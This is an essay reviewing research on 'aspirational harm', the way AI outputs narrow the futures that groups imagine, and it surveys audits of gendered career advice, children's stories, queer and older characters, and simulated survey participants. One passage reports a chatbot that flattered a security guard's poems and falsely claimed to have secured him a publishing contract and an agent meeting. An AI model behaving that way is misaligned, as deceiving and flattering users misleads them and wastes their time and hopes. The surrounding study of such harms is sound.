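The psychologist James J. Gibson, in *The Theory of Affordances*, coined the noun "affordance" for what an environment offers an animal, whether good or bad. A flat, rigid surface at knee height affords sitting, but a seat at an adult's knee height may be useless to a child. An affordance is therefore a relation between a thing and whoever might use it. In Fazelpour and Magnani's example, a flight of stairs affords climbing to many people but not to someone in a wheelchair.

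In *Affording Imagination*, McClelland and Dunin-Kozicka (2024) argue that objects can also prompt people to imagine. A wrapped present gives people an opportunity, or "affordance", to imagine what is inside it, which they couldn't do if the present weren't there. They suggest that noticing these affordances helps people select what to imagine, out of everything they could. In *Embodying mental affordances*, Bruineberg and van den Herik (2021) call it an open question whether Gibson's idea of affordances can be extended to explain mental acts at all. The argument about AI doesn't depend on the answer, because it needs only the weaker claim that the images and stories around people affect which possibilities they consider.

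Fazelpour and Magnani use the term "aspirational affordance" for the ways shared concepts, images and stories open or close possibilities that people can imagine and aim for. A school leaver considers only a handful of the thousands of lives they could imagine. A novel about a country vet might add that life to the list, fill in its details if it is already there, or make it look unbearable. Repetition has a less obvious effect. People tend to judge a thing more likely when it comes to mind easily, so a life they have often seen pictured may seem more attainable than one they have to piece together themselves.

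People may not notice a possibility that is open to them, or may notice it and not take it up. An expert can build software in Microsoft Excel, while a beginner sees a table. A reader may understand that a college advertisement promises a fulfilling career but ignore it because she has no money or because nobody expects her to go. One girl could get an idea from a generated picture of a woman surgeon, another could learn nothing new from it, and a third could think it was about other people. Fazelpour and Magnani cite research in which statistical disparities in AI portrayals did not reliably predict what viewers came to believe. This makes their account more credible than one in which every biased picture harms its viewer, but it also means they can't infer harm from the pictures alone.

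### A flattering picture can still narrow

Fazelpour and Magnani define aspirational harm as occurring when AI outputs distort, restrict or reduce interpretive resources (the shared stock of images and stories) so that some group becomes less able to imagine what its members could be, how the future could differ, or how to get there.

They distinguish aspirational harm from representational harm by the interest each one damages. People have an interest in others portraying their standing and abilities properly, and a portrayal that fails to do so is a representational harm whatever its consequences. Aspirational harm can occur even when every portrayal gets these right. For example, a system might keep showing women, and not men, looking after others, in portrayals that are flattering and statistically accurate. These portrayals don't rank women below men or deny that women can do other things,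 but a viewer who sees little else has less material for imagining what a woman might become.

The example of the nurturing women is less clear-cut than it looks, because Corvi and colleagues' scheme also counts flattering stereotypes as representational harms and would include this one. Representational and aspirational harm still differ, because a demeaning picture is a representational harm even if it influences nobody, while a narrow picture does aspirational harm only if it changes what someone can imagine.

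Audits have found something like the nurturing women. *Exposing the Unsaid* (2026) examined how an open model, Apertus-8B, completed the sentence "After receiving their degree, [name] wants to become a". Women's names led mostly to caring, assisting and teaching jobs, while men's names led to a more varied set that included footballers and musicians. The model had not been further trained to act as an assistant, so this is better evidence about the writing it learned from than about what users of commercial chatbots see. *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found that models gave mostly women's names for nurses and psychologists, in line with labour statistics, and almost none for engineers, plumbers and carpenters. That may be close to the truth for plumbers, but it gives a girl who asks about engineering in Persian almost no women to picture as engineers.

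### One way to succeed

Fazelpour and Magnani discuss a case where the developers have already tried to deal with that problem. A career-guidance system avoids linking jobs to gender, and encourages girls to go into science by telling them about successful women scientists. But the women it describes all followed much the same career path, and all are resilient and thrive among men. Fazelpour and Magnani compare them to the "amazing bounce-backable woman", a figure that the sociologists Gill and Orgad found in other media.

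The system has improved the representation of women and may help to correct unfair hiring, but it shows girls only one way to succeed in science, which is to be tough. A girl who likes chemistry but hates confrontation could conclude that science isn't for her. Employers and colleagues may also come to expect women to be tough as well as good at chemistry. Women scientists may have needed so much resilience because their workplaces treated them badly. If so, the system presents a result of past injustice as a requirement for doing science.

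The case is hypothetical, but the mechanism is plausible. Fazelpour and Magnani point out that many technical corrections for bias rely on assumptions about what a typical or successful member of a group is like, and so can make the group's members look more alike. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) reports a related result in career essays written by a language model. Given a neutral prompt, the model assigned stereotypically male occupations to male and female subjects at the same rate, 67.5%, and almost never assigned stereotypically female ones to either. An auditor who checked only for a gap between the sexes would have passed the model. But many different jobs count as stereotypically male, so the result is evidence of a tilt towards such jobs but not of a single idea of success.

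Recent commercial models also advise women and men differently. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent language models 86,000 queries about negotiating a job, on behalf of otherwise identical women and men. When the models gave open-ended advice, 80% of the mentions of childcare support came in advice to women, and 89% of the mentions of client engagement came in advice to men. In a second experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. They ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and company shares and help with relocation higher for men. The prompts did not mention anyone's family or preferences.

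This kind of advice affects which goals people consider before deciding what they want, which is close to what Fazelpour and Magnani have in mind. But Born and colleagues measured what the models recommended, not how people responded. They say behavioural and long-term studies would be needed to establish later effects on careers.

### Whether AI differs from older media

Novels, films and advertisements gave people ideals long before chatbots did, but Fazelpour and Magnani think AI deserves separate scrutiny, partly because its influence is more personal and less public. People who have seen the same film can argue about its heroine, whereas a chatbot adapts its answer to one user, who may treat it as a coach or a friend, and nobody else sees the answer. The audit of negotiation advice supports the point about privacy. A woman whose chatbot puts parental leave near the top of her list would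 have to see a man's list to notice anything odd, and as Born and colleagues observe, the advice looks like the personalisation that people want.

Parents and careers teachers have always given advice in private too. A chatbot's private advice is in one respect easier for outsiders to investigate, because researchers can ask it the same question thousands of times, changing only the pupil's name. Users can also ask a chatbot for other suggestions, which they can't do with a film. The claim that people take up a chatbot's ideals more readily than a film's is so far a reasonable guess, based on how close some users feel to these systems.

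Generative AI also influences people who never use a chatbot, because writers, film-makers, advertisers and game designers now work with it. Fazelpour and Magnani call this influence "ecological", meaning that it changes the whole environment in which people produce stories. They add that a tool can give each professional more ideas while making the profession's ideas more alike. Audiences often can't tell where AI has contributed, so they can't allow for its influence. Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions a critically acclaimed novel that lost its eligibility for a French literary prize in September 2026, amid accusations that AI had generated much of it. Such suspicions about a book that critics admired suggest that even experts find it hard to tell AI writing from human writing. The case also suggests that some cultural institutions will resist AI's influence, but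 it doesn't show whether AI makes novels narrower.

Fazelpour and Magnani's remaining reason is that a few companies supply most of these systems. When many people produce culture, one odd ideal does little damage because other sources offer alternatives, but if a handful of systems supply much of what everyone sees, an accident in one of them can start to look like a norm. They doubt that openly released models or personal settings will change this, since large companies still control most of the computing power and data, and users choose from what the same few models can produce.

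The negotiation audit complicates this argument. All four companies' models recommended higher salaries for men, but the gap ranged from $1,594 for Meta's model to $15,915 for Anthropic's. More competition might dilute an extreme result like Anthropic's, but it would do less to reduce the bias toward men that all four models share. That bias presumably comes from similar training text and similar ideas about men and women. Born and colleagues found that the models' priorities closely followed 500 American adults' ratings of which terms suit a breadwinner and which suit a carer. Concentration therefore seems a better reason to worry about individual models' quirks than about common stereotypes, which a hundred small companies might reproduce just as closely.

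### Knowing the way as well as the destination

The psychologists Hazel Markus and Paula Nurius introduced the term "possible selves" in 1986. Lee and Oyserman (2023) explain in *Possible Selves Theory* that these are the selves people believe they might become, and that they matter for people's goals and motivation. People hope for some of them, expect others and fear others. In *Possible Selves and Delinquency*, Oyserman and Markus (1990) asked 238 people aged 13 to 16, in groups that differed in how delinquent they were, to describe their possible selves. The groups hoped for many of the same things but differed markedly in what they expected and feared.

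The study was not about media and cannot show what caused the differences, but it suggests that asking pupils about their dreams is a poor way to detect narrowing. A girl can sincerely hope to be an astronaut while expecting to work in her aunt's shop, and a steady supply of similar stories may affect what she expects rather than what she hopes for.

Stories could also influence how people interpret setbacks. Oyserman and Destin (2010) argue that people take difficulty as a sign that an activity is important if it fits their sense of who they are, and as a sign that it is "not for people like me" if it doesn't. Two pupils with the same bad mark in physics might therefore draw opposite conclusions. If years of pictures have contributed to one pupil's idea of who does physics, their effect may appear only when the work gets hard.

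Aspiring also takes practical knowledge, and in *The Capacity to Aspire* the anthropologist Arjun Appadurai (2004) argues that the main inequality lies there. Poor people want things as much as anyone does, such as doctors for their children or tin roofs for their homes. But he calls aspiring a "navigational capacity" because people use a sort of map to connect what they want now with a larger idea of a good life. Richer people have had more chances to try things, see what happens and tell one another about it. Poor people's maps have fewer destinations, and they have a weaker sense of how to get from one to another. Appadurai attributes this to poverty, which gives people fewer chances to practise aspiring and get better at it, and not to a lack of intelligence.

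His main example is an alliance of slum dwellers' groups in Mumbai, which won a contract to build community toilets on a scale previously reserved for private developers and government bodies. Its members had to deal with contractors, engineers and banks, and convince sceptics that they could deliver. In doing so, they developed a collective ability to plan and argue for something better.

On this account, a chatbot that suggests twenty careers gives someone more goals to consider, but not necessarily more ways to reach them. It could also explain which exams a course requires or how to apply for a grant, as well-off families do for their children. This could greatly help someone with nobody else to ask, but it wouldn't replace the practice.

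*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies Appadurai's idea to AI and describes what can go wrong. A security guard in Guangdong, China, who worked twelve-hour shifts, discussed his poems with a chatbot for months. It praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and named a place where he should meet an agent, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took them by train to the company's office in Hangzhou.

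The chatbot gave this man a goal and a false account of how to reach it, but it did not narrow his imagination. Ji thinks the same advice is more dangerous to people like him, because a user with knowledgeable friends can check it, while someone without them may have no other guidance and be harmed more by the lost time. The argument is conceptual, and one extreme case can't establish how often this happens. Still, an evaluation that rewards a system simply for naming more possibilities, attainable or not, would miss this serious kind of failure.

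### Narrower than what?

Every story leaves out most of what could be told, and everyone's ambitions are influenced by other people. Ji accepts this, listing teachers, families, markets and stories among the influences, but sees a special danger of AI in "algorithmic compression", in which a system turns many slow, revisable influences into one quick, coherent plan that users take for their own before they have had time to test it. This describes how advice can narrow a person's thinking, but an assessor still needs to specify a baseline against which to judge the advice as narrow.

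Workforce statistics are the obvious baseline for judging gender stereotypes in a model's output. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) cites an audit by Kotek and colleagues, who found that models exaggerated gender stereotypes well beyond the American figures. Comparing output with statistics can expose exaggeration, but the pictures of nurturing women would pass because they were accurate. A test for equal treatment of the sexes would miss a different problem, since the career essays treated men and women alike and still leaned towards men's work.

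A more useful comparison is with whatever the person would otherwise have met. A girl whose school had no careers advice gains even from the resilient chemist, because she has at least heard of a woman chemist. But she has lost something if the chatbot replaced a teacher who knew a dozen local scientists of different temperaments. This comparison fits the ordinary meaning of harm as making somebody worse off. However, by this standard a system does no harm if it is no worse than a bad careers office, so the comparison can establish harm but not how good the advice ought to be.

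Fazelpour and Magnani regard this harm as more than epistemic. They call it "agential" because it limits the selves people can be and the options they can take. Their reason holds in some cases but not others. A girl who believes that women can't become engineers is mistaken about the world. Another girl would readily say, if asked, that women can be engineers, yet the idea never occurs to her when she thinks about her own future. Her problem is in how she deliberates about what to do, since she already knows the relevant fact. The distinction matters in practice because a questionnaire about beliefs would detect only the first girl's problem.

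A harder objection is that the concept covers too much. Dull films limit people's imagination, and so does a piano teacher who tells a mediocre pupil that she won't play professionally. *From Precision Medicine to Precision Education* (2026) proposes an AI model of each student, a "digital twin", which might show that students similar to one struggling in engineering did as well or better after moving to health informatics. Recommending that move could be excellent advice. The paper also warns against a twin that quietly steers students from minorities, or those whose parents never went to university, out of engineering, but any single recommendation might look the same in both cases.

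Fazelpour and Magnani deal with this by considering only aspirational harms that reinforce injustice or social subordination, leaving the wider category to later work. This excludes the piano teacher and most dull films. It also means that somebody has to connect a narrowed imagination to an unjust pattern before it counts. They acknowledge that the restriction leaves work to do on children, whose beliefs are less settled.

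The definition should cover advantaged groups as well as disadvantaged ones. The models that gave women advice about parental leave gave men less of it. A man who never thinks of asking for leave has also lost a possibility, and his partner will probably end up doing more of the childcare. His narrower imagination helps maintain the division of labour that holds back her career, so it belongs within the definition even though men as a group earn more.

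### What an assessor would have to show

Suppose that a school wants to know whether its careers chatbot does this kind of harm to girls. The school would first have to name the possibilities that girls may be losing and explain why they are relevant, because no adviser can mention everything. Engineering apprenticeships at a nearby factory would qualify more easily than space travel. It would then need to examine many conversations to see whether the chatbot offers these possibilities to girls less often, in fewer versions or with vaguer instructions than to boys with the same marks and interests. It should also compare the chatbot with the school's previous careers advice, because otherwise it can't tell whether the girls are worse off.

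Evidence about the girls has to come from them, so the assessor could ask which careers they have considered, which they expect to have, and what they would do next to get there, then compare their answers with those of similar girls who had different advice. If the losses follow an existing disadvantage, as they would if girls dropped engineering and boys with the same marks didn't, the case falls within Fazelpour and Magnani's restricted definition. A shorter list of careers isn't necessarily a bad sign, because a girl who names only one may have made up her mind. The assessor should ask her whether she ever considered others and, if so, why she gave them up.

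## Measuring how differently a system portrays groups

An assessor can collect some of the evidence about a careers chatbot without involving any pupils. She sends it the same request many times, changing only whether the pupil is a girl or a boy, and compares the two sets of answers. Born and colleagues studied advice on job negotiations in this way, and other researchers have applied the method to stories. An identity-swap audit of this kind has six steps:

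1. Choose situations in which the identity should make little difference, such as a chat about the holidays. Leave the rest of the request open, because a detailed request dictates the topics and hides the choices the model would have made.
2. Write each request once and change only the words that name the identity. Include a version that names the majority ("a straight man") as well as one that leaves the identity out ("a man").
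3. Draw many outputs for every version.
4. Delete the identity words from the outputs, so that the comparison doesn't merely detect the label.
5. Compare each group's outputs as a whole, including their words, topics and roles.
6. Show a sample to people who don't know which version of the request produced it.

People designing an audit can easily forget to include a prompt that names the majority identity, such as "a straight man." Writers rarely use that phrase unless sexuality already matters to the story, so naming any sexuality may change what a model writes. An audit that compared "a gay man" only with "a man" could not separate the effect of the character being gay from the effect of mentioning sexuality at all.

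### Queer characters in five ordinary settings

Ghosal and colleagues followed all six steps in the audit that produced the holiday stories. They tested four models that anyone can download: Gemma 3, Llama 3.3, Qwen3.5 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The settings were everyday chat, renting a home, seeing a doctor, work, and letters of recommendation. In half of the requests, the model played the person with the stated identity, and in the other half it played someone dealing with that person, such as a landlord. They collected 100 answers to every request, for a total of 18,600 texts per model in each setting.

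Their list had twenty queer identities, such as "trans woman" and "gay man". Another nine were "marked" non-queer identities, which explicitly describe the person as not queer ("cisgender person", "straight woman"). The other three, "man", "woman" and "person", were unmarked.

They then trained a simple program, which ignores word order, on half of the texts. It learned which words were typical of each group and used them to guess the group of each remaining text. They measured recall, the proportion of a group's texts that the program assigned to the right group. For Gemma's everyday chats, recall was 94% for queer characters, 83% for marked non-queer ones and 76% for unmarked ones. Recall was highest for queer texts in almost every comparison. The exceptions were Llama's medical conversations, where it was about the same for queer and marked non-queer patients, and Qwen's letters of recommendation,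 where it was higher for unmarked students than for queer ones.

These figures probably overstate the difference. The queer group had far more texts than the others, and a program that picks the most common group in unclear cases will do well on that group for that reason alone. This could explain much of the gap for gpt-oss-120b in the housing setting, where recall was 85% for queer texts, 38% for marked non-queer texts and 33% for unmarked texts. The deletion of identity words also seems incomplete. "Binary" was among the words most typical of Gemma's queer texts in three settings, presumably left over from "non-binary". Some of the words most typical of gpt-oss-120b's unmarked texts were fragments of computer code, such as "kwargs", which are unrelated to gender.

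### Turning a difference in topics into a number

Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of wording can sway the sorting program, so they also compared topics. Another program grouped the texts by subject, which gave the share of each group's texts on each topic. They measured how far apart two groups' shares were with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, and call the result "topic divergence":

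JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), where mᵢ = ½ (pᵢ + qᵢ)

Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of topic i in the two groups' texts, and mᵢ is their average. Each half of the formula measures how far one group's shares are from that average. With logarithms to base 2, the result is in bits. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the groups have no topic in common. An invented example with three topics shows how it works:

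| Topic (invented figures) | Straight characters | Gay characters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing family | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.35 |
| Food and travel | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.30 |
| Conflict over identity | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

For the straight characters, the sum is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.35) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.30) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.35), which is about 0.243. The same sum for the gay characters is about 0.188. Averaging the two gives a divergence of about 0.22 bits.

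The number doesn't show which topics differ or whether the difference is bad. If the two columns were swapped, so that the straight characters were the ones quarrelling about their identity, the divergence would still be 0.22. Small samples also inflate it. Even if both groups' texts covered the same fifty topics equally often, two samples of a hundred texts each would differ by roughly 0.2 bits by chance.

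To test whether the differences could be due to chance, Ghosal and colleagues shuffled the group labels many times and checked how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. The real differences were larger than chance would explain for all four models in all five settings. With so many texts, however, even a slight difference would pass this test. The scores also can't show which setting or model is worst, because the program produced a separate list of topics for each combination of setting and model.

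The topics are more informative than the scores. Simulated doctors and queer patients talked disproportionately about hormones, transition and sexual health, while other patients had a wider range of complaints. Ghosal and colleagues compare this to "trans broken arm syndrome", in which doctors ask transgender patients intrusive questions about their gender during visits for unrelated problems. In every setting, queer characters' texts focused more on pronouns, misgendering and discrimination. Characters explicitly marked as non-queer were clichéd too. In everyday chat, the words most typical of Qwen's marked non-queer characters included "electrician", "plumbing", "sports" and "buddies".

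The groups differed least in letters of recommendation. All three groups' letters had many topics in common, and Ghosal and colleagues conclude that models can avoid the pattern. The genre may partly explain the overlap, since a letter of recommendation has to be about the student's work. But the sorting program still recognised 92% of Gemma's queer texts, whose typical words included "resilience" and "navigating".

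### What readers noticed

For the human check, Ghosal and colleagues took 204 everyday chats each from Gemma and Llama, half of them from queer characters, and deleted the identity words. Three LGBTQ+ raters judged each text on a five-point scale from "definitely non-queer" to "definitely queer".

Some texts contain no clue to whether the character is queer, so raters can only guess. If each guess is like a coin toss, all three raters will call such a text queer one time in eight. A higher rate of unanimous verdicts implies that some texts do contain clues, and the size of the excess shows how many. Ghosal and colleagues used this reasoning to estimate that 38% of Gemma's queer texts and 74% of Llama's were recognisable, and that raters were almost always right about those. They counted "undecided" as a vote for queer. Counting it as a vote for non-queer gives 37% and 70%, so the finding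 doesn't depend on that choice. The estimates for non-queer texts do depend on it and are much less reliable.

A character can be recognisable without being narrow. A gay man who mentions his boyfriend while planning a skiing trip is easy to identify, and nobody should want the model to leave the boyfriend out. The human check is worrying only in combination with the topics, which show that the identifying clue is so often a problem in the character's life. The check would have been more useful if the raters had also been asked, for example, whether the character has anything else going on in life.

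### Bedtime stories for sons and daughters

In *Once Upon a Bias*, Muthukumarana, Godaliyadda and colleagues (2026) varied the listener's identity instead of the character's. They asked 16 models for a short bedtime story for a daughter or a son, told by one of 12 narrators (such as a mother, an uncle or a family doctor) in a family from one of 35 countries. After discarding refusals and failures, they had 62,873 stories. They counted words from published lists, including words for "agency" (striving and achieving) and "communion" (caring and belonging).

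| Kind of word | Daughters, per 1,000 words | Sons, per 1,000 words | Change for sons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| Assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| Ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| Sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The last column adjusts for model, country and narrator. The career percentage can mislead because it rests on only 320 words in the whole collection. The other differences are consistent but small. In a 150-word story, sons get under half a word more about agency and under one word fewer about sociability, so a parent reading a single story would not notice them.

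Averaged over the models, stories used more agency words and fewer communion words for sons, whichever country or narrator the request named. The size of this difference varied widely between models. The ratio of agency words to communion words was about 49% higher for sons in stories from Claude Sonnet 4.6, while for Mistral 7B the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Models also differed in which words changed. GPT-4.1 used fewer communion words for sons and about as many agency words, whereas one version of Gemma 3 used more agency words and about as many communion words.

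Word counts are a rough guide to what happens in a story. Three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and judged which story in each pair put more emphasis on each quality. Their judgements of communion matched the word counts fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The correlation was 0.25 for agency and 0.04 for ability, neither clearly different from zero. So there is good evidence that daughters hear more words about caring, but the count of agency words doesn't show that sons' heroes do more. The hero also isn't always the same sex as the listener, and the counts include words about every character.

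An earlier dataset, *BIASEDTALES-ML* (Ouyang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a model's portrayal of groups depends on the language it writes in. It contains 349,920 children's stories generated by three small models in eight languages, with variations in the child's gender and the family's nationality, religion and class. The two larger models used more words for warmth and relationships in girls' stories in every language, but other patterns varied between languages, which an audit in English alone would have missed. Qwen linked boys with intellect, most strongly in Arabic and Russian, and Llama linked them with agency, most strongly in Japanese and Spanish.

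The smallest model, with one billion parameters, had gender association scores close to zero, which made it look the fairest. Ouyang and colleagues attribute these scores to its limited ability, because its stories were so generic that they hardly described anyone. In Swahili, however, the same model had a relatively high Jensen-Shannon divergence between the adjectives used for boys and those used for girls, and about four in ten of its stories failed an automatic check that they were in Swahili. Bad writing can therefore make a model look fair on one measure and biased on another, so an auditor should read some of the stories before trusting either measure.

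### Older characters and the default hero

In *Despite her age, Margaret was eager to make a change* (2026), Sojib, Hossain and colleagues examined 594 stories from Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Llama 3.1. They requested each story for an older adult, a younger adult or simply a person, on one of 22 everyday subjects, such as online banking or making friends. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, recorded the main character's age, who solved the central problem and who helped.

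A younger character helped in about 55% of the stories for older adults, and a character of the hero's own age helped in only 8%. Sometimes the helper took over. In one story a daughter decides to renovate her father's home for his safety, and in another a refrigerator locks its protein drawer to protect its owner. Older heroes solved the central problem themselves in 46% of stories, compared with 57% for younger heroes, but that gap could be due to chance. There is therefore better evidence that older characters receive help from younger ones than that they can't manage without it.

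The wording of the prompt may explain part of this. A story "for an older adult" could be one about an older person or one written to suit an older reader, and a patient grandson would make sense in a story meant for a reader who wants to learn online banking. Asking for a story "about an older adult" would have been a cleaner test.

Praise could be patronising too. The paper's title quotes a story in which Margaret wants a new career "despite her age", which implies that ambition is surprising in an older woman. A method that counts positive and negative words would score that sentence as flattering.

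In the stories about "a person", the hero's median age was 30, compared with 23 in the younger group and 72 in the older one. Only 6% of these heroes were between 40 and 59. Fifteen were 60 or over, all from Gemini, which also named 64 of its 66 older heroes Arthur. When the request didn't mention age, the hero was nearly always a young adult and rarely middle-aged.

### When a model answers for a group

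Researchers and companies have begun to replace survey participants with language models, telling a model to answer as a blind person, for example. The model's answers are then treated as claims about what members of the group think. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) tested this practice on 16 American identities, with 3,200 human participants and four models from 2023, including GPT-4.

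They looked for two faults. The first, misportrayal, is when a model answers as outsiders imagine a group's members would, rather than as the members do. To detect it, they collected answers from members of each group and from other people pretending to be members, then measured which set the model's answers resembled more. They used six measures of resemblance on each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons. When the models were asked what it is like to have the identity in America today, their answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 18 of the 24 comparisons for people with impaired vision, 16 for non-binary people and 23 for White people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration while answering as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

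Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training data. Text on the internet rarely states who wrote it, so when the words "blind person" appear, the author is often sighted. White people seldom mention being White, which may be why the models' answers for them resembled other people's impressions. The problem didn't appear when the task was to judge whether a message was offensive, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

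Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. On nearly every measure, all four models gave less varied answers than real members of the group. When GPT-4 answered as a non-binary person, it repeatedly mentioned the difficulty of having one's pronouns ignored. Among the non-binary participants, one wrote about using both "he" and "they", and another described misconceptions about who qualifies as non-binary. The models' training, which rewards the most likely answer, also helps explain the flattening.

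The models are old, but later work suggests that the problem persists. In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues compared how 193 people and five open models rated 50 groups. The models rated historically marginalised groups more negatively than the people did, and privileged groups more positively. Some of this gap could reflect people's reluctance to put a prejudice in writing. In *Personas Are Not People*, Harry and Feng (2026) argue that simulated people are also too consistent. A real person may be formal at work and joke at dinner, but a simulated one follows the same written profile everywhere. They prove, under two stated assumptions, that no fixed profile, however detailed, can reproduce how a particular person changes between situations. Their own alternative, which switches between identities such as parent and employee,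 did not fully match real people either.

Replacing participants with a model causes problems beyond inaccuracy. If a charity surveys a simulation of blind people, real blind people lose a chance to say what matters to them. This is close to the exclusion that Fricker calls hermeneutical marginalisation. Wang and colleagues accept that a model can reasonably supplement participants, for instance in a pilot study or where the material would distress them.

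### How the request names the group

*Marked Personas*, a 2023 paper by Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, introduced an early method for finding stereotypes in such answers. The method looks for "marked words", which appear significantly more often in descriptions of a given group than in descriptions of a reference group, usually White people or men. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) applied it to five newer open models and 15 combinations of ethnicity and gender. The models' self-descriptions as Black women featured "strength" and "resilience", those as Middle Eastern men "hospitality" and "faith", and those as non-binary people "gender" and "identity". Researchers using this method don't have to guess the stereotypes in advance, but not every marked word reflects a stereotype.

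More surprisingly, they found that the number of marked words fell in all five models both when the request gave a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", instead of "a Hispanic woman", and when it gave the person's identity as answers in an interview. One model wrote nearly all its self-descriptions in a language other than English when told to think of a Hispanic person, but almost never did so when given a surname.

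Using names to indicate a group can cause problems. Given a surname common among Black Americans, one model invented a history enthusiast from Paris. A name may also produce fewer stereotypes only because the model fails to link it to the group, which does not show that the model portrays the group more fairly. Auditors should therefore use several ways of indicating the group and report the results for each separately, because users mention their identity in all of these ways and a system that behaves well with one may not with another.

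### Deciding what to compare a portrayal with

Equal treatment is the usual baseline because an auditor can check whether the groups' stories differ without any information from outside the model. But the portrayal of the comparison group may be unrepresentative as well. If a developer made older characters resemble the default hero described by Sojib and colleagues, the stories would misrepresent older people by showing many 72-year-olds starting their careers.

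The more serious objection is that some groups do face different problems, and a system that ignores this is also misleading. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 tests of fairness for language models and found that a model that ignored group differences could do perfectly well on 32 of them. They link this to well-known cases in which Google's Gemini drew racially diverse Nazis and suggested Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China.

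Their own test has 16,000 questions. In half of them the right answer treats two groups differently, and in the other half it treats them alike. The first score is the proportion of the first half that the model gets right. The second is the proportion of correct answers among all the questions where the model treats the groups differently. A model that always picked the right group to single out, but never recognised when to treat people alike, would get 100% on the first score and 50% on the second.

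Newer models can apparently tell when group membership is relevant, but they don't always do so. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership was relevant before answering. This gave the best result in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test. They conclude that models often fall back on equal treatment because it is the easier rule. But the "right" answers on these tests are partly value judgements. One question is whether there should be an effort to recruit more Black than White college teachers, and someone who opposes affirmative action would mark the answers differently.

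The same idea can improve an audit of stories. An auditor could run the audit once with prompts where identity shouldn't matter and again with prompts where it should, such as a request for a coming-out story. A good system would portray the groups similarly in the first case and differently in the second. A system that told a straight man's coming-out story the same way as a gay man's would fail, even though its topic divergence would be zero.

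It is hard to decide which settings are neutral. Christmas with the family may be more difficult for gay men on average, so some difference in the holiday stories could be fair. Ghosal and colleagues allow for this by accepting differences that reflect a documented disparity. But statistics on discrimination don't show how often people mention discrimination when a friend asks about their plans. Most of the queer texts they examined were replies to small talk like this, or to a landlord, a doctor or a boss.

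Population statistics offer another standard for measuring how often groups appear at all. For *Language Models Generate Widespread Intersectional Biases in Narratives*, Shieh, Vassel and colleagues had models from 2023 write 500,000 stories about American students, workers and couples, using prompts that didn't mention race or sexuality. They divided each group's share of the characters by its share of the American population. White characters made up 71% to 84% of the total, depending on the model and subject. The typical ratio for other racial groups was between 0.22 and 0.66, so some appeared less than a quarter as often as they would have if the stories had matched the census. Non-heterosexual couples accounted for less than 3% of the romances.

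They also compared roles in stories with a powerful and a less powerful character, such as a doctor and a patient. In workplace stories, Asian women were 3.75 times as common in the weaker role as in the stronger one. Counting characters alone would not have revealed this, and giving a group more characters doesn't help much if they are all patients. They estimated the characters' race from their names, which is unreliable for individuals and for small groups. The census is also not an obvious goal for fiction. If stories matched it, a group that makes up 1% of the population would get one character in a hundred, and most readers would never encounter one. Where the statistics result from injustice, matching them can also preserve it, which was Engelmann and Susser's objection to accuracy as a standard.

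Comparing a model with human authors shows whether AI makes things worse than they already were. Muthukumarana and colleagues did not make this comparison, and they mention research showing that traditional fairy tales also give male and female characters different things to do. Their models may therefore be more or less stereotyped than existing children's books. Sojib and colleagues cite earlier work in which models' descriptions of marginalised groups contained more racial stereotypes than people's did. As with careers advice, a system can be no worse than what came before and still not be good. The result also depends on which books are used, since a model would look much better compared with the Brothers Grimm than with this year's prize-winners.

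Asking members of the group would settle some of these disputes. Researchers could ask several hundred gay men and several hundred straight men the question about holiday plans, and count how many in each group mention conflict over their identity. If a fifth of the gay men did so and two-thirds of the model's gay characters did, the model would be exaggerating, and this conclusion wouldn't depend on assuming that gay and straight men should sound the same. Participants in the survey study by Wang and colleagues provide this kind of evidence on other questions, though the wording of the questions distorts their answers somewhat. A woman asked "What is it like to be a woman in American society today?" will naturally talk about being a woman, and may say little about the rest of her life.

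Such accounts also depend on who gives them. An American online panel leaves out people who don't use the internet and provides no information about gay men in Lagos. Members of a group disagree with one another, and some have absorbed outsiders' stereotypes about them. An auditor who averaged their answers would again hide the differences within the group, so the model's answers should match the spread of theirs as well as the average.

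## Measuring how alike a system's stories are

A system could pass an identity-swap audit by telling the same story about every group, because the audit doesn't measure variety within each group. To measure that variety, researchers collect many stories and work out how much they have in common.

### One plot for 236 countries

Rettberg and Wigers (2025), in *AI-generated stories favour stability over change*, collected 11,800 stories from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 50 for each of 236 countries. They used the prompt "Write a 1500 word potential Norwegian story", changing only the nationality. They included "potential" because, in early tests, the model often summarised existing novels without it. They counted words across the whole collection, read the Norwegian, American, Palestinian and Israeli stories closely, and sampled stories from many other countries. After the first ten stories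 from a country, the same material kept recurring.

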